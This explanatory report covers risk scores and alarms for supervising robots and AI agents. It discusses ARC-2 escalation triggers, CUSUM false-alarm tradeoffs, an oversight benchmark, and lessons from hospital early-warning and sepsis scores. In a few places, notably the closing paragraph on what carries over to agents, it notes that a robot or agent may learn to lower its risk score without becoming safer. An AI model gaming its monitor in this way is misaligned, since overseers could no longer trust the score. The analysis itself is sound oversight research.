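Changes in the environment get a different response from the other three. If a quiet ward fills up with patients on walking frames, the robot may be working as before, but its certificate no longer covers the conditions. Eide and Holt would recertify the robot or revise the permitted conditions rather than reduce its authority. That seems too lenient if recertification takes weeks, since the robot would keep working in conditions that nobody had tested.

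### Four triggers in order

| Trigger | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | Any collision, excessive force, or sudden exit from the permitted area | Immediate move to a safe state, possibly an emergency stop |
| Extreme value | One ability far outside its certified range | Narrower permissions and compulsory re-evaluation |
| Spiral | Large, fast deviations that are correlated across subsystems | Narrower permissions and re-evaluation, then suspension or revocation if necessary |
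| Composite score | A weighted total of all the measurements crosses a threshold | More monitoring, reduced scope, or more human oversight |

A simpler design would use only the third row, responding only when the deviation is large, growing fast and correlated across subsystems. Eide and Holt reject this because it misses a sudden failure in one part. If a robot abruptly loses the ability to recognise people while everything else works, the deviation is large and growing fast but not correlated across subsystems, so the rule doesn't trigger and the robot continues with full authority. The first two rows cover such failures because one reading is enough to trigger them.

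Correlation is also a different kind of measurement from size and speed. It helps identify the cause, since one faulty subsystem suggests a local problem, while several drifting together suggest a problem with the model or its fit to the environment. But it doesn't measure how serious the problem is, so Eide and Holt argue that it should not count as a vote alongside the other two.

The composite score comes last because real spirals are rare, so most alarms from any rule that combines the signals will be false. Eide and Holt therefore propose that an alarm trigger an extra check rather than a suspension. Checking a healthy robot wastes a few minutes, whereas suspending it unnecessarily could close a service.

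Checking fixed limits first would protect the person near Robot B, which was dangerously close despite its good readings on other measures, but only if the designer made distance a hard limit. Eide and Holt's examples don't include a distance limit. A collision detector reacts only after the robot has touched something, and so, usually, does a force limit. The protective separation distance used for industrial robots would fill this gap. The responses that the composite score can trigger also need a clearer boundary. "Reduced operational scope" counts as a minor response, but elsewhere in the scheme, narrowing a robot's permissions starts a procedure that can end with the robot stopping.

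### Average run length

Eide and Holt would calibrate the composite's threshold using its average run length, the mean time between false alarms. If a system checks a score every second, and each check has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, the average run length is 1/0.0001 = 10,000 checks, or about 2.8 hours.

For a supervisor with forty such robots, that means a false alarm about every four minutes. Limiting the whole fleet to one per eight-hour shift would require a chance of about 1 in 1.15 million per check. For a single robot, the waits also vary widely around the average. Half are shorter than 1.9 hours, and the chance of at least one false alarm in a shift is 94%. *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (2025) covers thresholds that limit the probability of a false alarm within a fixed period.

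A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays the detection of real problems. *Multi-rank Subspace Change-point Detection with Application in Monitoring Robotic Swarms* (2025) therefore fixes a minimum average run length, then analyses the delay. The necessary delay depends on whether the monitor evaluates each reading separately or accumulates evidence across readings.

### Cumulative-sum charts

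A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, accumulates evidence. After each reading it calculates

C = max(0, previous C + z − k)

Here z is how far the reading is above normal, in standard deviations, and k is a small allowance. The alarm sounds when C exceeds a threshold, h. In normal operation, subtracting k pulls C back towards zero, so only a run of high readings can push it above h.

*Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), a set of university course notes, gives an example with k = 0.25 and h = 5.597. A small shift begins after the tenth reading, when C is 1.57. The next three readings are 2.09, 0.99 and 2.90. Each is below 3, a common alarm level for single readings, but they raise C to 3.40, 4.14 and then 6.79, which exceeds h and sets off the alarm.

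The next table compares the two methods when a score rises by one standard deviation and stays there. It assumes one independent, normally distributed reading per second and k = 0.5. The CUSUM delays use an approximation from Bourazas's notes.

| Mean time between false alarms | Mean delay, single readings | Mean delay, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 11 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 1,000 seconds (17 minutes) | 55 seconds | 10 seconds |
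| 10,000 seconds (2.8 hours) | 305 seconds | 15 seconds |

Making false alarms a hundred times rarer adds nine seconds to the CUSUM's delay and almost five minutes to the single-reading method's. For a sudden jump of five standard deviations, the single-reading method is slightly faster. With the thresholds in the bottom row, it usually reacts to the first reading and the CUSUM to the second. Bourazas notes that practitioners often run both. Running both fits Eide and Holt's order well, with single readings for hard limits and extreme values, and accumulated evidence for the composite.

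These figures hold only if successive readings are independent, but a robot's readings one second apart are usually similar. In Bourazas's example, a correlation of 0.5 between successive readings cuts a CUSUM's average run length from 200 to 38. The usual remedy is to predict each reading from the previous ones and apply the chart to the prediction errors.

Tests on other kinds of system show the same trade-off. *KAISEN* (2026), which audits medical risk models, applied a CUSUM chart to 48 simulated shifts. Doubling the threshold raised the average run length from 10 to 52 monitoring periods and the mean delay from 1.5 to 2.9, but reduced the number of shifts detected from 41 to 38. The mean delays exclude missed shifts.

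*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) avoids that problem by counting a miss as the longest possible delay. It compares methods for detecting false statements by language models, all set to the same average run length. A better underlying score shortened the delay by 12.9 tokens (fragments of words), and accumulating evidence shortened it by another 4.5. A designer with a poor composite score should probably improve its signals before refining its alarm.

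### One bad reading

Eide and Holt base a robot's authority on its worst confirmed performance rather than its average, because a robot that averages 0.85 but once fell to 0.20 may be more dangerous than one that always scores 0.60.

But taking the worst reading ever recorded makes every false low permanent. If 1% of readings are falsely low because of a faulty sensor or a careless assessor, the chance of at least one in 300 readings is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%. The robot's authority could only fall, and after enough time it would have almost none. Sahoo's minimum for drones has a similar weakness, but it covers six signals at one moment, whereas here the errors build up over years.

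Eide and Holt therefore quarantine a single low reading. It lowers the robot's permanent floor only if a second reading confirms it or someone establishes that the measurement was sound. If errors are independent, the chance that the second reading is also wrong is only 1%, but a stuck sensor will repeat its wrong reading, which will then count as confirmed.

Quarantine can also hide a real but intermittent fault. If a robot fails to detect a person in one of every 50 encounters, it would pass ten repeat tests in a row 82% of the time, and the operator might dismiss the original failure as a sensor error. For faults like this, checking the original recording is much better than repeating the test. Eide and Holt leave it to others to decide how long quarantine should last and what should count as confirmation.

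The quarantine seems to conflict with the rule that one extreme value narrows a robot's permissions immediately. The safest way to combine them is to restrict the robot at once but wait for confirmation before changing the permanent floor. After recertification the old floor no longer applies, but the new tests must cover every confirmed failure that led to it.

### Withdrawing authority without stopping

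A monitor may withdraw a robot's authority while the robot is halfway through lifting a patient from a bed to a wheelchair. Stopping there would leave the patient hanging and may injure them. Eide and Holt therefore treat withdrawing authority and stopping as separate actions.

In their procedure, the robot first switches to a restricted mode and slows down. It then moves only as far as a safe intermediate position, such as one where the patient is sitting with support, and asks a qualified person to take over. If nobody responds within a set time, the robot makes a controlled stop. The industrial standard IEC 60204-1 defines three kinds of stop. The first cuts power immediately, the second brakes and then cuts power, and the third brakes and keeps the power on. The third is likely to be safest for a robot holding a patient, because without power the arm would depend on its brakes.

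Hard limits are difficult to handle during the lift. Eide and Holt write that a breach may require an immediate power cut regardless of the task, but the force could exceed the limit because the patient has slipped. The designer has to decide in advance what the robot should do in that case, and the answer will differ from that for a warehouse robot carrying a box. Eide and Holt give no time limits for the steps, which they say depend on the task.

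A handover is only useful if somebody is close enough to help. ARC partly deals with this by requiring live supervision whenever a robot physically assists a person, so a trained staff member should already be watching the lift.

### Regaining authority

Restrictions in ARC-2 can take effect automatically, but a robot's authority can be expanded only through human review. Eide and Holt's reason is that an operator can reverse an unnecessary restriction, but may not be able to reverse an injury caused by a robot with too much freedom.

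Better scores are also ambiguous. The robot may have improved, had easier tasks, learned to do well on the measurements, or got worse at something nobody measures. Good results over a long period therefore justify only a review.

Under Eide and Holt's scheme, a suspended robot returns in stages. It first proposes actions that a person must confirm, then works under full supervision, and regains its authority after an audit of what went wrong. If suspension were permanent, operators would have a reason to hide problems. The confirmation stage is probably the weakest, because it relies on routine approvals.

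False alarms do more harm when a robot's authority is slow to restore. If a robot works normally for an average of 30 days before a false alarm removes its authority, and restoration takes ten days, it spends a quarter of its time restricted for no reason. This is a strong argument against letting a noisy composite score trigger suspensions.

### A simulated watcher

Eide and Holt have not tested ARC-2, even in simulation, and have no data for setting its thresholds. They call this the most important gap in their work and ask robot operators for false-alarm rates, missed events and average run lengths.

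*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) simulated a related design for a robot arm on a mobile base. Software outside the agent checks each action in advance, monitors it as it runs, and manages recovery. Across 1,000 trials, it blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions before they started and detected 61.3% of violations that arose during an action, such as excessive force.

The second figure mostly reflects an assumption. The simulated watcher detects each violation at random, with a probability of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 depending on the setting. These probabilities average 0.60, so a result close to 60% was almost inevitable, and the simulation gave 61.3%. Qin and colleagues attribute the extra 1.3 percentage points to violations that last long enough to give the watcher another chance to detect them, but the difference is smaller than the typical variation between their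 batches of trials.

They acknowledge the concern about circularity and respond by varying the probability from 0 to 1. Detection rose from 0% to 96.4%, and the share of violations after which the robot carried on unsafely fell from 79.6% to 0%. These results show that the rest of the system acts on the watcher's alarms, but not how well a real watcher would detect violations. The experiment did not measure how often the watcher interrupted safe work, so the results show no downside to higher sensitivity, and an operator couldn't use them to choose a threshold.

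The watcher detected only 24.8% of cases in which a person came too close. It is designed to check for people only in the setting meant for shared spaces. A hard distance limit would be safer if it applied in every setting, since people also walk into areas that are supposed to be empty.

### Testing whether a robot asks for review

*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark for how well people can control a robot, rather than how well it does its job. In one example, a kitchen robot can't find a mug and needs a supervisor's approval to open a cabinet where it might be. The robot completes the task whether or not it asks first, but it passes the test only if it asks.

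One of the benchmark's measures, review-trigger correctness, is whether a robot requests a review when the rules require one. A designer of a composite score needs to know something close to this. The benchmark also tries not to reward robots that refuse everything.

The experiment covered 125 simulated household scenarios and four robot controllers. The published results give no separate figure for review-trigger correctness. The nearest measure, whether the robot escalated failures appropriately, gave all four controllers a perfect 1.00, including one that just keeps retrying. The results for human intervention are more informative:

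| Controller | Overall score | Human interventions detected | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has explicit rule checks | 0.94 | 100% | 70% |
| Picks the most feasible action | 0.72 | 0% | 90% |
| Writes its own control code | 0.64 | 56% | 88% |
| Aims only to finish the task | 0.58 | 0% | 90% |

The second controller missed every human intervention but still came second overall, because the overall score is an equally weighted average of four parts and good results on the others offset the failure. One part, recovery, was close to 1 for every controller, so it raised all the scores without helping to separate them. The ranking stayed the same under three sets of weights, but none of them gave most of the weight to accountability, the part that includes human intervention. Ranked on accountability alone, the second and third controllers would change places.

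The explicit rule checks clearly helped in these scenarios, but they reduced the number of completed tasks. The same team also wrote the rules, the correct answers and the controller that follows them. Qin and colleagues concede that nobody has calibrated the score's weights. They advise reporting each part of the score alongside the total, which would at least let a buyer notice a robot that ignores people.

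### What EU law requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems, intervene in their operation, and stop them. As Eide and Holt point out, the stop procedure must let a system "come to a halt in a safe state", which may not mean cutting its power immediately. Providers must also monitor their systems after sale and check whether they still comply. The Act doesn't prescribe a composite score or any of Eide and Holt's measures for this monitoring.

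These duties do not apply yet. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the duties, gives late technical standards and unprepared national authorities as reasons. Before the regulation was adopted, Soares (2026) warned in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that systems sold before the new dates could stay outside the rules unless somebody significantly modified them.

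Not every robot that works near people is high-risk. A robot can be high-risk if its AI is a safety component of a product. Under the amended rules, whether the AI is a safety component depends on whether the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A score used to stop a robot before it hits somebody would probably qualify, but a similar score sold only for improving efficiency probably would not.

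For many robots, another amendment may matter more than the delay. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the EU moved its Machinery Regulation to a different list in the AI Act to avoid overlapping rules. Most of the Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to products on that list, so a factory robot manufacturer's obligations will come mainly from machinery law.

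## Hospital early-warning scores: composites tested against outcomes

Hospital staff have used early-warning scores since the 1990s to find patients who are getting worse. The scores combine different signals, such as pulse and temperature, and staff call a doctor when the total gets too high. Robot supervisors want to use composite risk scores in much the same way, and Ramesh and colleagues modelled their robot health score on hospital triage. Hospitals also record which patients later die or go into intensive care, so researchers can check early-warning scores against far more outcomes than anyone has for robots or software agents.

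### Scoring a patient by hand

NHS England requires acute hospitals and ambulance services to use the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2). The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) lists the points NEWS2 assigns. The last column shows the scores for a hypothetical patient with a chest infection.

| Signal | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | Patient |
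|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer, 25 or more | 22 → 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 96% or more | 94–95% | 92–93% | 91% or less | 95% → 1 |
| Breathing extra oxygen | No | – | Yes | – | No → 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less, 220 or more | 108 → 1 |
| Pulse | 51–90 | 41–50, 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less, 131 or more | 104 → 1 |
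| Consciousness | Alert | – | – | Newly confused or not fully awake | Alert → 0 |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0, 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less | 38.4 → 1 |
| **Total** | | | | | **6** |

None of these readings is alarming by itself, but a total of 6 calls for an urgent review. The total also determines how often staff must check the patient:

| Score | Response | Next check |
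|---|---|---|
| 0 | Routine care | Within 12 hours |
| 1–4 | A nurse decides whether to do more | Within 4–6 hours |
| 3 points on any one signal | Urgent review, usually by a ward doctor | Within an hour |
| 5–6 | Urgent review, with a decision on whether to call the critical care team | Within an hour |
| 7 or more | Emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills | Continuous monitoring |

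Robot A's score and Sahoo's score for drones both include the time since the last review, which can dominate the total. NEWS2 leaves that time out and uses the score to set the deadline for the next review. A robot operator could easily do the same. Under NEWS2, staff can also escalate care whenever a patient worries them, whatever the score.

### One extreme reading

Under the third row of the response table, a doctor must see any patient with a single 3-point reading, even if all the other readings are normal. New confusion, for example, scores 3 on its own. In the original 2012 version, a single 3-point reading triggered the same level of alert as a total of 5. The Royal College of Physicians lowered the priority of these readings after an analysis of a large patient dataset found that escalating care for every one would have increased the workload by 40%, compared with escalating at a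 total of 5, and detected only 3% more bad outcomes.

Separate limits can also miss very sick patients. A patient who scores 2 points on every signal except consciousness totals 12 without any extreme reading. A study of almost 104,000 admissions compared NEWS with 44 sets of rules that call a team when any one signal is extreme. NEWS was good at identifying the patients who got worse, while the single-signal rules set off many alarms. This is some of the best evidence that a composite can do better than separate limits.

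The result may not apply to robots, though. The NEWS working party noted that one vital sign rarely changes much while the others stay normal, because illness usually disturbs several at once. A robot can easily be in danger when only one signal is abnormal, as Robot B was, so it still needs a distance limit.

### Where the points came from

The working party chose signs that nurses already measured. It set the points by reviewing existing scores, analysing patient data and discussing the results, so NEWS is partly based on judgement, like most of the robot scores.

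Before the launch, members of the group tested the score on 198,755 sets of readings from 35,585 admissions to one British hospital. They compared it with 33 other scores on discrimination, which is how well a score separates patients who will get worse from those who won't. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who gets worse has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

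In a 2013 comparison of early-warning scores, Smith and colleagues found that NEWS best predicted a cardiac arrest, an unplanned move to intensive care or death within 24 hours. Its AUC was 0.87 for the three events together, 0.89 for death and 0.72 for cardiac arrest. These results may have been too favourable, because the same database had informed the design of the score. External validation avoids this problem by testing a score on patients from other places, and NEWS has since done well in many such tests. In one, with 2,003 sepsis patients in Scottish emergency departments, the share who died within 30 days was 5.5% for a first score of 4 or less, 11.3% for 5 or 6, 13.3% for 7 or 8, and 27.6% for 9 or more. These figures also provide a rough calibration, which none of the hand-weighted robot scores has.

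Recent reviews are more critical. *Modifications to the National Early Warning Score 2*, a survey of proposed changes, cites a study of 28 American hospitals in which NEWS was the most efficient of five common point scores. But it notes that NEWS2 uses the same normal ranges for everyone and ignores trends, so a patient who has gone from 0 to 4 in an hour gets the same score as one who has been at 4 all week. *Improving the Predictive Accuracy of the National Early Warning Score 2* adds that NEWS2's accuracy is limited, particularly for events more than 24 hours away.

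### Treating the score instead of the patient

Some people with chronic lung disease should have an oxygen saturation of only 88–92%, and giving them too much oxygen can make carbon dioxide build up dangerously in their blood. The original NEWS scored them like everyone else. Doctors worried that staff would turn up the oxygen to bring the score down. NEWS2 therefore has a second scale for these patients:

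| Patient on extra oxygen, with a target of 88–92% | Original scale | Second scale |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation 90%, as intended | 3 + 2 = 5 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Saturation 97%, dangerously high | 0 + 2 = 2 | 3 + 2 = 5 |

The original scale triggered an urgent review for patients who were being treated correctly and gave a low score to patients who had received an overdose. A robot designer could make the same mistake by using one normal range for machines that do different jobs. A motor temperature that is normal for a robot that lifts pallets might indicate a fault in one that carries letters.

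### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is life-threatening organ damage caused by the body's reaction to an infection. In 2018, Epic Systems, an American company that sells hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Unlike NEWS, the model's first version had weights fitted to past cases. It used logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum and converts it to a probability-like scale. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

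Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals, which had not supplied any of the data for building it. The patients had 38,455 hospital stays, and sepsis occurred in 7% of them. The AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. With an alert at a score of 6, which is within Epic's recommended range, the results were:

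| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model caught a third of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. Doctors were already treating most of the patients it caught. Only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts to find one such patient.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains much of the gap between the two AUCs. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, the study's senior author, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that was not clinically meaningful.

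### Why most alarms are false

A model can have good sensitivity (the share of events it catches) and good specificity (the share of safe cases it leaves alone) and still give mostly false alarms. Suppose that an event happens in 1% of cases and that a score has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Among 10,000 cases, 100 have the event and the score catches 90 of them. It also raises an alarm for 10% of the other 9,900, which is 990. The share of alarms that are true is

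90 / (90 + 990) = 8.3%

The same score gives very different results at other base rates:

| Base rate | True alarms per 10,000 cases | False alarms | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.09% |

At a base rate of 1%, catching every event would raise the share of true alarms only from 8.3% to 9.2%. To make half of the alarms true, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to 0.9%. Dangerous moments are probably rarer for a well-run robot than sepsis is for a hospital patient, so the lower rows of the table are more relevant to robots.

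People who get many false alarms start to ignore them or respond more slowly, which is called alarm fatigue. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. Its first COVID-19 patient had arrived a few weeks earlier. The new disease may have made the model less accurate, but even accurate alerts can overwhelm staff on a ward full of very sick people.

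Another hospital abandoned its first sepsis alert because clinicians stopped engaging with it. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* reports that the team set the replacement's threshold with alarm fatigue in mind and accepted a sensitivity of 76%, below their target of 80%.

### Predicting sepsis or predicting the doctor

A sepsis model uses hospital records, which include what doctors have already done. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, a model that counts antibiotics as a sign of risk will give the patient a high score. The prediction will look accurate but give the doctor no new information, a problem researchers call label leakage.

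Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the first Epic model depended on signs of treatment. These signs were antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood in severe illness. The team discarded more and more of the model's later predictions for 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan.

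| Predictions included | AUC | Sensitivity | Share of alerts true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model is no better than chance. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of all stays, so picking patients at random would have been right about as often. An earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less data, which could lower its accuracy even without leakage. But the usual test for such models, shown in the middle row, clearly overstated the model's accuracy, because 85% of the sepsis patients had some sign of treatment before they met the criteria.

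Removing antibiotics from the inputs would not fully solve the problem. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* points out that doctors order some tests only when they already suspect an illness, so the mere presence of a result can reveal their suspicion.

A robot's risk score could have the same fault. Supervisors tend to check the robots that worry them, so recently checked robots may have more accidents than average. A model fitted to those records could give time since the last check a negative weight, which would make the neglected robots look the safest. A designer should test the score only on readings from before anyone intervened.

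### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of using one weighted sum, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

Wong and Singh also co-authored the paper on the largest test of the new version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems, each of which had retrained the model. The new version's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients.

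| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerts true | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the best discrimination, but a smaller share of its alerts were true than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. The thresholds also differ greatly. A hospital in Michigan that copied Emory's threshold of 37 would have missed many more cases than Emory did. A company with robots at several sites will therefore probably need a separate threshold for each.

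The new version depends less on what doctors have already done. When Wong and colleagues used only predictions from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a retrained copy on 198,494 visits in the Mass General Brigham system, with the scores hidden from staff. Removing predictions made after a blood culture or antibiotics did not lower the AUC, but removing those made after the first lactate order lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75, so the model probably still relies partly on doctors' earlier actions.

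These studies also can't show whether the model finds patients doctors would miss, because their main definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics, so an untreated patient doesn't count as a case. The definition may also date the illness too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before the official onset. A model that gives three hours' warning of the official onset could therefore alert four hours after a good doctor would have started treatment.

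### How the test changes the result

Dutta and colleagues tested the same predictions against three standard definitions of sepsis and got AUCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85. The choice of patients made an even bigger difference. Under the main definition, the AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. In two-thirds of visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and many of these patients were presumably easy to recognise as low-risk. A robot company could inflate its results in the same way by including hours when the robots were parked.

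The model's measured accuracy also depends on whether researchers judge it once per patient or at every prediction. The model updates its score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, judged it both ways on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. The AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, with about six false alerts for each true one. It was 0.62 when they judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

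Other teams found a smaller gap. Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 for individual predictions over the same eight hours, but they had retrained the model on local patients. The Boston team used the standard version and averaged its results for each hour of the stay, so the model's measured accuracy gained little from the fact that most sepsis appears soon after arrival.

Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to reduce alarm fatigue. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53. They suggest that early false alarms silenced later, correct ones. An operator who mutes a robot's alarms could let a sharp rise in the score override the mute.

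### Do the alerts save lives?

Good predictions help a patient only if staff respond and have an effective treatment. Scott, Jackson and colleagues (*Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, 2026) looked for every study that compared hospitals or periods with and without these scores, and found 20. Across 11 of them, the odds of dying in hospital were 21% lower with the score (95% confidence interval 6% to 34%). None of the studies reported harm to patients.

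However, the evidence is weak. Seventeen of the 20 studies compared one period with an earlier one, so other improvements in the meantime could explain the result. Only one was a randomised trial, and it tested the score together with staff training and a new way of communicating. Scott and colleagues rate their certainty in the evidence as low.

Trials of sepsis alerts are more encouraging. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving timeliness of antibiotic administration*, randomly assigned 598 emergency patients to ordinary care or care with a warning flag that also alerted a pharmacist. Patients with the flag got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours instead of 3.0 and spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks, though the pharmacist may have contributed as much to these results as the prediction did.

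Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger trial, *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, with about 60,000 patients in 45 Saudi wards. The wards switched on an alert at different times, in random order. After statistical adjustment, deaths in hospital within 90 days were 15% lower with the alert. The alert used a simple composite that gives one point each for fast breathing, low blood pressure and altered consciousness, and triggers at two points. A simple score can be useful if the staff who receive the alert know what to do next.

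### Equal weights

The Saudi alert gave its three signals equal weights. The psychologist Robyn Dawes defended this approach in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). He compared experts' predictions with two kinds of weighted sum. One had weights fitted by regression and tested on new cases, and the other put the signals on a common scale and simply added them. The table shows how closely each method's predictions correlated with what happened:

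| What they predicted | Experts | Fitted weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Students' grades | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Whether a psychiatric patient was psychotic or neurotic | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.34 |

Fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the cases used to fit them, and this problem gets worse with fewer cases. Equal weights avoid it. They performed clearly worse than fitted weights only in the last row, where the researchers had data on more than 800 patients, compared with about 110 graduate students in the first row.

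Moderate changes in the weights also affect a sum less than people expect. If Robot A's four signals have equal spreads and are unrelated, the correlation between its score and an equally weighted one is

1 / (2 × √(0.30² + 0.35² + 0.15² + 0.20²)) = 0.95

If each pair of signals has a correlation of 0.3, the figure rises to 0.98. A designer without accident data would therefore do better to spend time choosing the right signals than debating whether a weight should be 0.30 or 0.25.

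Dawes's result has limits. The designer has to know which signals matter and whether each one raises or lowers the risk, and an irrelevant signal gets as much weight as a vital one. Equal weights can't represent interactions, such as an engine fault that matters mainly near the shore. A score can also correlate well across all readings and still be wrong on the few that matter most. With equal weights, Robot B would score 0.25 while almost touching a person, lower than its original 0.35.

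### What carries over to agents

Operators can copy the hospitals' methods more easily than their scores. They could run a new score silently for a few months, as the Boston and Mass General Brigham teams did, then count how many alarms it would have raised and how many real problems it would have caught before anyone intervened. Judging the score's accuracy gets harder once the alarms are live, because if a supervisor stops a robot in time, no accident follows and the alarm looks false in the records. Operators could reduce this problem by having someone review a sample of alarms and judge what would probably have happened without the intervention.

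Fitting the weights to accidents is much less practical because serious accidents are rare. Wong and colleagues had 7,401 cases of sepsis, whereas a company with 40 robots, each working 4,000 hours a year, would have 1.6 serious accidents a year if the rate were one per 100,000 hours. An old rule of thumb in medical statistics is to have at least ten events per fitted weight, so four weights would need 40 accidents, or 25 years of data. The company would have replaced the robots long before then. Near-misses are more common and could help, but the signals that predict them may not be the ones that predict serious accidents.

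Patients also resemble one another more than robots do. NEWS2 works across many hospitals because most adults have similar normal ranges for vital signs. Even so, the Royal College of Physicians excludes children and pregnant women and advises caution in patients with spinal cord injuries. A warehouse robot, a drone and a coding agent have no common normal range. Illness also usually gives some warning. The second Epic model's correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians' first response, whereas a robot may have less than a second before a collision.

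Finally, patients do not adapt to the score. Staff may change a reading by turning up the oxygen, but a patient can't lower their own pulse to avoid a doctor's visit. A software agent that learns from its risk score might find ways to lower it without becoming safer.

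## Tesla's driver safety score and the gaming of composites

Drivers, unlike patients, can easily adapt to a score, and in September 2021 Tesla gave them a strong reason to. Many owners wanted the beta version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that drives on city streets under human supervision. To get it, they had to let their car score their driving from 0 to 100. Tesla North's *How Tesla’s Safety Score (Beta) is Calculated* (2021) reported that seven days of scores would determine eligibility. Tesla's *Q3 2021 Update* (2021) confirms that the company used the score to choose drivers when it expanded the beta that October, and says the score would also set insurance prices.

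### Scoring two drivers

Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions* gives the full 2021 formula, which the company fitted to 6 billion miles of driving data. It predicts collisions per million miles:

collisions = 0.682854 × 1.014495^W × 1.127294^B × 1.019630^T × 1.001444^F × 1.317958^D

- W is the number of forward collision warnings per 1,000 miles.
- B is hard braking: the time spent braking above 0.3 g (losing more than 6.7 mph in a second) as a percentage of the time spent braking above 0.1 g.
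- T is the same kind of percentage for sharp turns, with limits of 0.4 g and 0.2 g.
- F is unsafe following: the time spent less than one second behind the car in front, as a percentage of the time spent less than three seconds behind it. It counts only at 50 mph or more.
- D is 1 if the car switched off its driver assistance because the driver ignored three warnings, and 0 otherwise.

The score is then 115.382324 − 22.526504 × collisions, so a driver with zeros throughout gets 100. Here are two hypothetical drivers:

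| Factor | City driver | Multiplies risk by | Motorway driver | Multiplies risk by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warnings | 10 | 1.155 | 5 | 1.075 |
| Hard braking | 3% | 1.433 | 0.5% | 1.062 |
| Sharp turns | 2% | 1.040 | 1% | 1.020 |
| Unsafe following | 5% | 1.007 | 50% | 1.075 |
| Forced switch-off | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Predicted collisions** | **1.18** | | **0.85** | |
| **Score** | **88.7** | | **96.1** | |

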